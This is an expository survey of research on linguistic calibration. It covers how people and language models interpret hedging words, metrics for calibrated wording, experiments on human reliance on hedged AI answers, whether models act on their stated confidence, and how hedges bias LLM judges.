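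For the other words, the size of the shift can be calculated from pairs of opposites. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their probabilities would add up to 100%. They add up to about 96% for models and 85% for people, so models read these two words an average of about 5 points higher than people do. The same calculation gives about 4 points for "probable" and "improbable", and 1 or 2 for "very likely" and "very unlikely". These shifts are small compared with the 30-point range covered by the middle half of people's readings of "likely". There was weak evidence that the shift is larger for negative words such as "unlikely".

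Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model interprets words the same way it uses them. They gave the model a number, asked for a word that describes it, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the word means. A model that always answers "50" would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but four models did worse than always answering "50", including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which were off by 27 to 28 points. Researchers often use small models like these to simulate readers because they take little compute to run.

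Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but did not remove the upward shift, and it sometimes led to nonsensical answers. In one trial, GPT-OSS-20B put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

Hedging words are also easier to interpret alone than in real text. A 2024 study by Belem and colleagues, cited by Petridis and colleagues, found that models read the same hedge as a higher probability when their own knowledge supported the statement it was attached to. People showed the same bias, but much less strongly. A simulated reader may therefore read "likely" as a higher probability in "likely *Treasure Island*" than in "likely *Kidnapped*" because its own knowledge supports *Treasure Island* as the answer.

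### How models choose hedging words

Petridis and colleagues expect people to underestimate the probabilities that models express with hedging words. If a model takes "unlikely" to mean 25% and a patient takes it to mean 20%, the patient will feel safer than the model's estimate justifies when it tells them that side effects are unlikely. This argument assumes that models use hedging words to express the same probabilities they assign to those words when reading.

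Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, simulated a forecasting program that outputs 100 estimates of the same risk, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and had nine models describe the result with two phrases. One phrase expressed how likely the event was, on a seven-step scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The other expressed how certain the forecast was, which depends on how much the estimates vary. People often confuse the two. When the World Health Organization's cancer agency put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens in 2015, the category was based on how strong the evidence was that processed meat can cause cancer, but many people thought it showed how much processed meat raises the risk.

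The main score, which the researchers call calibration, measures only whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers, with a deduction for phrases that a model never uses. A model that wrote "unlikely" for 60% and "likely" for 90% could get full marks. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, Qwen3-32B 0.78 and Qwen3-4B 0.70, and the other six models scored lower. Giving the models the most probable value and a measure of the spread, instead of the raw estimates, didn't help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the phrase rather than working out the statistics.

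A separate check compared the phrases with the probability ranges experts have assigned them, including those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, with almost no bias in either direction. Seven other models were off by 24 to 41 points. All nine tended to choose phrases that were too strong, which would make readers overestimate the probability, the opposite of what Petridis and colleagues expect. The two studies used mostly different models and different human standards, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they give little reason to assume that how a model interprets a word predicts how it uses that word.

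On certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Most models wrote "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" almost regardless of the data. This is partly due to the design, because the formula for the simulated forecasts kept the standard deviation of the estimates to at most about 7 percentage points. "Completely uncertain" was therefore never the right description, and a sensible person might have called all the forecasts "highly certain". The score also depends on the measure of spread. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used the variance, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

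Duan and colleagues tested whether models use more confident wording when their answers are right. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 hedge their answers, converted the hedges to numbers with the table of human values, and computed AUROC. AUROC was above chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where more confident wording went with more wrong answers and AUROC was 0.41. The researchers then fitted a new value for each phrase to best predict whether answers were right, which raised this AUROC to about 0.6.

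Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o assigns a low probability to "very likely", but their experiment doesn't show this. On science questions, GPT-4o's fitted value for "very likely" is 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and its value for "likely" is 0.000, compared with 0.655. These fitted values are weights for predicting correctness, based on 300 training questions per dataset, so a few answers can give a rare phrase an extreme weight. When Petridis and colleagues asked models directly, including GPT-4o, the models ranked the words as people do. All the published values for GPT-4o are also multiples of 1/31, as they would be if weights that spanned only 0.31 had been stretched to fill the range from 0 to 1. In that case, the zero for "likely" only means that it had the lowest weight in the comparison.

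The values suggest that GPT-4o's stronger phrases didn't reliably mark its better answers on these questions, since "I think" got a higher weight than "very likely". A table of how people interpret these phrases can't fix that, because the problem is when the model uses them.

### Stating numbers

The simplest way to keep readers from disagreeing about what a hedge means is to write a number, such as "75%". Anna, Ben and Carla then all start from the same number. Numbers are also more precise than words, but this advantage is small. Petridis and colleagues show that a vocabulary of k evenly spaced phrases has an unavoidable average error of 25/k points, because each phrase covers a range of width 100/k and the average distance from the middle is a quarter of that. With seven phrases, the error is only 3.6 points. Most of the error from using words comes from readers interpreting them differently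 rather than from having too few phrases.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues summarise earlier research on risk communication as a trade-off between numbers and words. Numbers are precise, but people with weak numerical skills often misinterpret them. Words are easier to grasp but mean different things to different people. Even doctors often lack training in statistics and struggle with risk estimates. A number can also be just as wrong as a word. A text can give both, as in "likely (about 75%)", so that readers who are comfortable with numbers can ignore the word.

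### Treating a phrase as a range of meanings

When people express uncertainty in words, an evaluation can account for disagreement about what those words mean. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) represent each phrase as a distribution over the probabilities it might stand for, instead of a single probability. They derived the distributions from a survey of how radiologists read phrases in medical reports.

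Their version of ECE spreads each prediction over the bins in proportion to this distribution. If a third of readers take "likely" to mean 60%, a third 75% and a third 90%, each use of "likely" adds one third of a prediction to each of those three bins. When the claims are true 75% of the time, the bins have gaps of 0.15, 0 and 0.15, and ECE is 0.10. A table that gave "likely" its average meaning, 75%, would have produced an ECE of 0. Errors from different phrases can still cancel out within a bin, as they did for the cautious and the trusting reader.

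Wang, Lam and colleagues used this measure on 2,662 pairs of radiology reports from a Boston hospital. In each pair, they treated the report on a chest X-ray as the prediction and the report on a CT scan, which shows more detail, as the truth. Calibration varied a lot between radiologists and between conditions. Conditions tended to be more common than doubtful phrases suggested and less common than confident phrases suggested.

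The method corrects miscalibration with rules for replacing phrases. Under these rules, a radiologist might change 30% of her uses of "likely" to "maybe". The method chooses the replacements that reduce calibration error most while keeping the overall mix of phrases similar, and it works the same way for a language model. Because the rules are written in words, people can read and apply them, which they couldn't do with an adjusted probability distribution.

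The method in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* requires a survey of the intended readers and a set of past cases with known outcomes. A rule that changes 30% of uses doesn't determine which 30%, so two patients with the same findings might get different words. The paper leaves open whether radiologists would accept such advice or could apply it mentally. The rules also adapt the text to the readers as a group, so an individual reader who takes "likely" to mean 90% will continue to do so.

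### Rewriting answers with rated hedges

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* applies the same idea to whole sentences. The method takes an answer that a model has already written and changes its hedges in four steps:

1. Estimate how confident the answer should sound, for example by sampling 20 answers and checking how many agree in meaning.
2. Correct this estimate with a curve fitted to questions with known answers.
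3. Look up the five hedges that come closest to the corrected estimate in a lexicon that stores a distribution of perceived confidence for each hedge.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with these hedges as a guide.

The researchers tested the method on five open models and three sets of questions. With agreement between samples as the signal, expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 45% to 59% when the correction curve came from the same set of questions, and by 30% to 62% when it came from another set. The rewritten answers were also better calibrated than answers from a prompt that only told the model to hedge. Looking up hedges in the lexicon worked better than giving the rewriting model the target distribution and letting it choose its own words.

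These gains were measured with three small models as the readers. The models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, rated the hedges for the lexicon and also judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded. The spread of each distribution therefore describes disagreement among these models rather than among people. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings collected by Tao and colleagues, but the models' prompt included reference values from that same work, which had filtered out much of the disagreement between people. The method also needs labelled questions and, for its best results, 20 samples per answer.

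To evaluate single answers, the researchers introduce a measure called Faithfulness Divergence. Despite the name, it compares an answer's wording with the truth, not with the model's intrinsic confidence. It represents readers' interpretations as a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average reading is a/(a + b), and the sum a + b is larger the more readers agree. When the truth comes out, the measure adds 1 to a if the claim was true or 1 to b if it was false, and calculates

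Faithfulness Divergence = (a + b) × KL(updated distribution, original distribution)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is meant to capture how surprised readers would be, and lower is better. Here are two phrases that readers take to mean 75% on average, for claims that are true 75% of the time:

| Readers | If the claim is true | If it is false | Average |
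|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree widely (a = 3, b = 1) | 0.15 | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| Mostly agree (a = 15, b = 5) | 0.16 | 1.44 | 0.48 |

As its inventors intended, the measure gives a false claim a worse score when all readers took it to be probable. But the phrase that readers disagree about gets a better average score, even though it communicates less well. The measure also rewards excessive caution. When readers agree almost perfectly, claims that are true 75% of the time have an average divergence of 0.50 if the wording suggests 75%, but 0.43 if it suggests 63%. A model trained to minimise the measure would learn to sound less sure than it should and to prefer ambiguous words. The researchers warn that it isn't a proper scoring rule or a training objective, and that it should be used alongside a calibration measure. The reported reductions of up to 66% in this measure are therefore weaker evidence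 than the drop in ECE.

### Making the claim vaguer

A model can also avoid hedging words by making a doubtful claim less specific, for example by changing Rory Byrne's birth year from "1949" to "the 1940s". Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) propose this in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, arguing that hedged answers are often hard to use in later tasks.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* treats every answer as a set of possibilities. "1949" is a set with one member, "the 1940s" has ten, and a refusal amounts to the set of all years. Conformal methods are statistical methods that use a sample of questions with known answers to decide how large such sets must be. To reach 90% accuracy, for instance, a system would make its answers vaguer until 90% of those on the sample were true. That rate is then guaranteed, on average, for new questions of the same kind. Readers are told the figure once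 and it applies to all the answers, so they no longer have to interpret "likely".

On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Jiang and colleagues found that vaguer answers were more often correct, as expected. They also fine-tuned a model to adjust how specific its claims are without a separate rewriting step.

A vaguer statement loses detail, and how much that matters depends on the decision. "The patient has condition A or condition B" might be true for 90% of patients who get such a note, but the note would be the same whether the split was 60% A and 30% B or 85% A and 5% B. The doctor gives the drug for B if its probability is above 10%, and the treatment for A if its probability is above 80%. With the first split, she should give the drug for B and do more tests for A. With the second, she should treat A and not give the drug for B.

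## Experiments on what people and programs do with hedged answers

Band and colleagues told their human readers to take numbers literally and to ignore anything they already knew. Outside such a study, readers have their own knowledge, can look things up and may not believe the numbers. A hedge helps them only if it changes their forecast and the new forecast leads them to choose a better action.

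### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Experiments with free readers measure three outcomes, which are easy to confuse:

- Trust is what readers think of a system or its answer, usually on a rating scale.
- Reliance is what they do with the answer, such as adopting it or looking it up elsewhere.
- Accuracy is how often their final decision is right.

A little arithmetic shows why one can't stand in for another. Take yes/no questions on which a system is right half the time. If readers adopt a share c of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones, then

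agreement = (c + w)/2

accuracy = (c + 1 − w)/2

With c = 80% and w = 60%, readers agree with the system 70% of the time and are right 60% of the time. If a hedge lowers both shares by 10 points, agreement falls to 60% and accuracy stays at 60%. If it instead lowers only w by 20 points, agreement also falls to 60%, but accuracy rises to 70%.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured all three outcomes. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes/no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. For the first group, half of the AI's answers had a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". The second group saw impersonal hedges ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."), and the third saw no hedges.

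People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the AI's answers, agreed with them less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggested that they got more right because they adopted fewer wrong answers, although they still adopted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that the two kinds of hedge differ.

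Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges can't have helped people by showing which answers were wrong. More likely, the hedges prompted people to think again or search elsewhere, and almost any other source is more accurate than a system that is right half the time. If the system had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges might have lowered accuracy. The experiment supports hedging as a way to reduce trust in a poor system, but it doesn't test calibration. LACIE's small human test comes closer to doing so, since its hedges came from training and people mostly rejected the answers that were wrong.

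### What people infer from an ordinary answer

A language model often has a better idea of whether it is right than its readers can get from its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this gap with 301 people. Each person read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they computed from the probabilities it assigned to words and didn't show to the participants. The table gives the AUROC of both for ordinary explanations:

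| Model | Questions | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

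In a second experiment, new participants saw explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. Their estimates followed the wording closely. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers better than with ordinary explanations. No participant used a system whose hedges were consistently reliable, though, and people who did might learn to give its hedges more weight.

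Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and matched hedges did not make these answers more or less accurate. Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to the participants' lack of knowledge. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

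Decision theory predicts the same result. Someone who knows nothing about a question with four options should pick the model's answer whether its chance of being right is 90% or 40%, as long as no other option is more probable. Better forecasts couldn't improve these decisions because the best action was the same for nearly every forecast. If the experiment had offered an option to say "I don't know" or to pay for a second opinion, the best action would have depended more on the forecast. The doctor with the clinical note has options like that, so the experiment is not evidence that hedges wouldn't help her.

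### Different phrases and different languages

Other experiments let readers choose between relying on an answer and looking it up. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers with different openings. The rate was 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The wide range shows that people act on hedges without being told to. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise, because the published rates are all multiples of 4%, which would fit a sample of only 25 readers per phrase.

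*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) gave the same choice to people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people per language pair. Each person saw 30 geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, each with the opening words of a model's answer, so any difference between the two languages comes from the same people reading them differently.

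| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers rely on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that are wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, using weak wording in 59% of its answers, but people also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese. The hedges therefore gave less protection against overreliance than they would have in English. Hedges are more common in ordinary Japanese, so readers may take them as a matter of style.

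Rathi and colleagues call the product in the last row the overreliance risk. It is a rough index because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia, and because multiplying them assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. A high value also doesn't necessarily mean that people decide badly. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, so if the penalty for looking something up is more than 11% of the penalty for a mistake, readers should rely on all of those answers instead of the two thirds they did rely on. The experiment measured reliance but set no penalty for looking things up or for being wrong.

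The difference between languages is firmer evidence, and it matters for the definition of linguistic calibration because a bilingual person counts as a different reader in each language. A model that is calibrated for her in English therefore needs a separate test in Japanese.

### Uncertainty for an answer, a step or a word

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that more detailed hedges can increase reliance on wrong answers, although they should also help readers find the doubtful parts of a long answer. They gave 192 university graduates who did not have medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with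 a percentage for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

Word shading raised agreement by about 6 points on both right and wrong answers. These changes cancel out in the formula for accuracy, and accuracy hardly changed. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but with 48 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

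People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps relied less on other sources. They clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They were also less sure of their own final answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without going elsewhere. However, people who saw it adopted wrong answers just as often as the group shown no uncertainty, so the diagram didn't help them spot errors.

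The groups behaved differently, but their confidence in the AI's answers and their final ratings of the system didn't differ significantly. Measuring trust alone would have missed the difference in behaviour.

The experiment tests typical uncertainty displays rather than calibrated ones. The researchers deliberately kept the model's own estimates, which are often overconfident about wrong answers. They also used a different estimation method and display at each level of detail, so the differences between groups can't be attributed to the level of detail alone.

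### First impressions of a confidence label

The largest of the experiments measured only trust and related impressions. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about plant care, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or badly wrong (for example, it advised watering a snake plant every day). Depending on the group, the answer came with a high or low confidence signal, source icons, both or neither. The confidence signal could be a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase such as "Plant experts agree".

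People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at an average of 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong answers 3.62. The confidence signal therefore influenced the ratings as much as correctness did, and both effects were small.

Low-confidence answers scored above the midpoint of the scale, even though someone who took "30%" literally would expect the answer to be wrong. The analysis found no sign that high and low percentages worked differently from the other signals. In contrast, the forecasts of Band and colleagues' instructed readers followed the numbers in the text.

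Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Using a number avoids disagreement about what "likely" means, but people can still disagree about what the number measures.

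The participants in the main experiment then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, but whether the answer was right had a very large effect. Among people who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

It makes sense that the effect disappeared, because once people know the truth, a confidence signal adds no information about that answer. It could still help them decide how much to trust the next one, since a system that signals low confidence when it is wrong is more useful than one that doesn't. People did react slightly in this way. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 after a low one. Part of this difference probably reflects people's higher trust at the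 start.

Warren and colleagues recommend cautious indicators because confident errors reduce trust the most. The effect was small, so the evidence for this is thin. An indicator that was consistently underconfident would lead readers to check answers they could have used as they were. Because the experiment used only one answer per person, it can't show whether people learn to use a calibrated indicator over time.

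### Whether models act on their own confidence

The reader can also be a program, and a program that acts for its user has to turn confidence into a decision itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this step with a method called RiskEval. A model can answer a question or abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, with λ stated in the prompt. Answering with confidence c has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ, so a model should answer only if

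c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

For λ = 1, the threshold is 50%. For λ = 10 it is 91%, and for λ = 100 it is 99%.

The models hardly reacted to the penalty, answering almost every question even at λ = 100. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, but this is correct, because the penalty for an error doesn't affect how likely the error is.

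Wang and colleagues then made the decision for the models by applying the formula to their stated confidence. The table shows results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are scaled for the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score when the model decides | Score with the formula |
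|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.004 |

They conclude that the models' confidence is often useful but that the models don't use it. On these questions, the results support only the second claim. The models overstated their confidence, and even with the formula, all ten scored below 0, the score a program would get by never answering. GPT-5 nano came closest to 0, probably because its confidence seldom reached 91%, so the formula made it abstain almost every time.

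### Wrong beliefs and wrong choices

Measuring how much loss each kind of failure causes requires problems with a known true probability. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such problems in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* and split a model's regret into two parts. Belief loss is the extra loss from taking the action implied by the model's stated probability instead of the best action. The optimisation residual is the extra loss from the model's actual action compared with the action implied by its stated probability.

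Suppose that in the doctor's decision about condition B, a needless treatment has a loss of 1 and a missed case has a loss of 9, so the threshold for treating is 10%. If the true probability is 30%, treating has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and not treating has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7.

| Stated probability | Action | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
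| 30% | Treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Don't treat | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 30% | Don't treat | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | Treat | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Better calibration would fix the problem in the second row but not the one in the third. In the last row, the model acts correctly despite its stated probability, which is therefore a poor guide to its actions.

The main test gave models a table of past cases from which they could work out a probability for a new case. They stated the probability and chose an action in separate conversations. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no regret when they reasoned first. On harder problems, their regret came mainly from wrong probabilities. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 also chose badly on simple problems. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probability and asked only for the action, it picked the best action reliably with reasoning and 87%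 to 90% of the time without.

This is the most direct support here for the idea that a good forecast leads to a good decision, provided that the model reasons and someone has specified how bad each outcome would be. RiskEval also specified this, but its models mostly failed to act on it, including some that reasoned. In RiskEval, though, the decision was about the model's own answer, and Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep habit of always answering.

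Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with different rewards. In one task, similar to the doctor's, the model reads a clinical note, estimates the probability of a respiratory infection and decides whether the patient needs further evaluation. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities, but the decisions improved much less when the model made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but left the stated probabilities almost as inaccurate as before. Both the probabilities and the decisions improved when the training rewarded both.

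Another simple remedy was to keep the model's stated probability in the conversation. Even before any training, this improved Qwen3-8B's decisions, although the probability was no more accurate. After training on probabilities, it lowered total regret in all three tasks. A written hedge can therefore help a program's next step as well as a human reader, provided the hedge is still in the program's input when it makes the decision.

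### Relying on an imperfect partner

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested how well seven models decide how far to rely on a partner's work, using 324 simulated collaborations. In each, a model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the partner's work or pay for a backup. The partner's reliability follows stated rules, so a program can compute the best choice at every point. The partner doesn't hedge, so the study tests how models act on evidence of reliability rather than how they interpret words like "probably".

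GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other models did so in 56.5% (Qwen3.8 27B) to 81.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of them. These models usually detected when a partner had become less reliable, but often responded too strongly. For example, after a partner's failure, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 bought a guaranteed contract when a cheaper one that rewarded performance was better.

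The models often bought unnecessary checks. A check is worth buying only if its result could change a decision and the benefit of that change exceeds the check's price. Suppose a test could move the doctor's estimate for condition B from 30% to either 20% or 40%. If she would prescribe the drug in both cases, the test is useless for this decision. In 32 scenarios where no check was worth its price, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. The models bought 108 needless checks in total, of which 61 would have been useless even if they had been free.

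This makes the human experiments harder to interpret, because more checking usually counts as a good sign in them. If checking takes time and the answer is probably right, a reader who checks less may be making a better decision.

In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence, which amounts to a perfect forecast. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. The numbers are small, and most decisions had been right already, but the models still made mistakes with perfect forecasts. The guarantees of decision calibration assume a reader who minimises expected loss. When a decision has several stages, that reader must work out both the immediate loss from each action and what the action would reveal.

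### Hedges and model judges

Models also respond to hedging when they grade answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models as judges on 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, which it marked right or wrong. The researchers added phrases of certainty or doubt to the answers without changing their content. Since the judge had the reference answer, these phrases should not have affected the grade.

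The table shows how often two judges gave the correct verdict on answers from GPT-4:

| Judge | Answer graded | No added phrase | Phrase of certainty | Phrase of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Right | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Wrong | 46.8% | 61.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | Right | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | Wrong | 67.9% | 73.7% | 76.2% |

Llama 3 8B marked more than half of the right answers wrong when they came with a hedge. It also caught more of the wrong answers, but only because it was more likely to mark any hedged answer wrong. On this set of 844 right and 156 wrong answers, its accuracy fell from 87% to 54%. Hedges affected the larger Llama much less, and the bias generally shrank as models grew, though even GPT-4o showed some of it. Human judges based their verdicts on content and weren't swayed by the hedges.

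Judges also compare two answers and pick the better one. When the researchers added hedges to a stronger model's answers, judges switched to the weaker model's answer in over 30% of cases. A leaderboard based on these choices would penalize models for hedging, and training on them would teach models to stop. Band and colleagues' test largely avoids this problem because the program that checks correctness receives only the reader's top answer, without the hedges.
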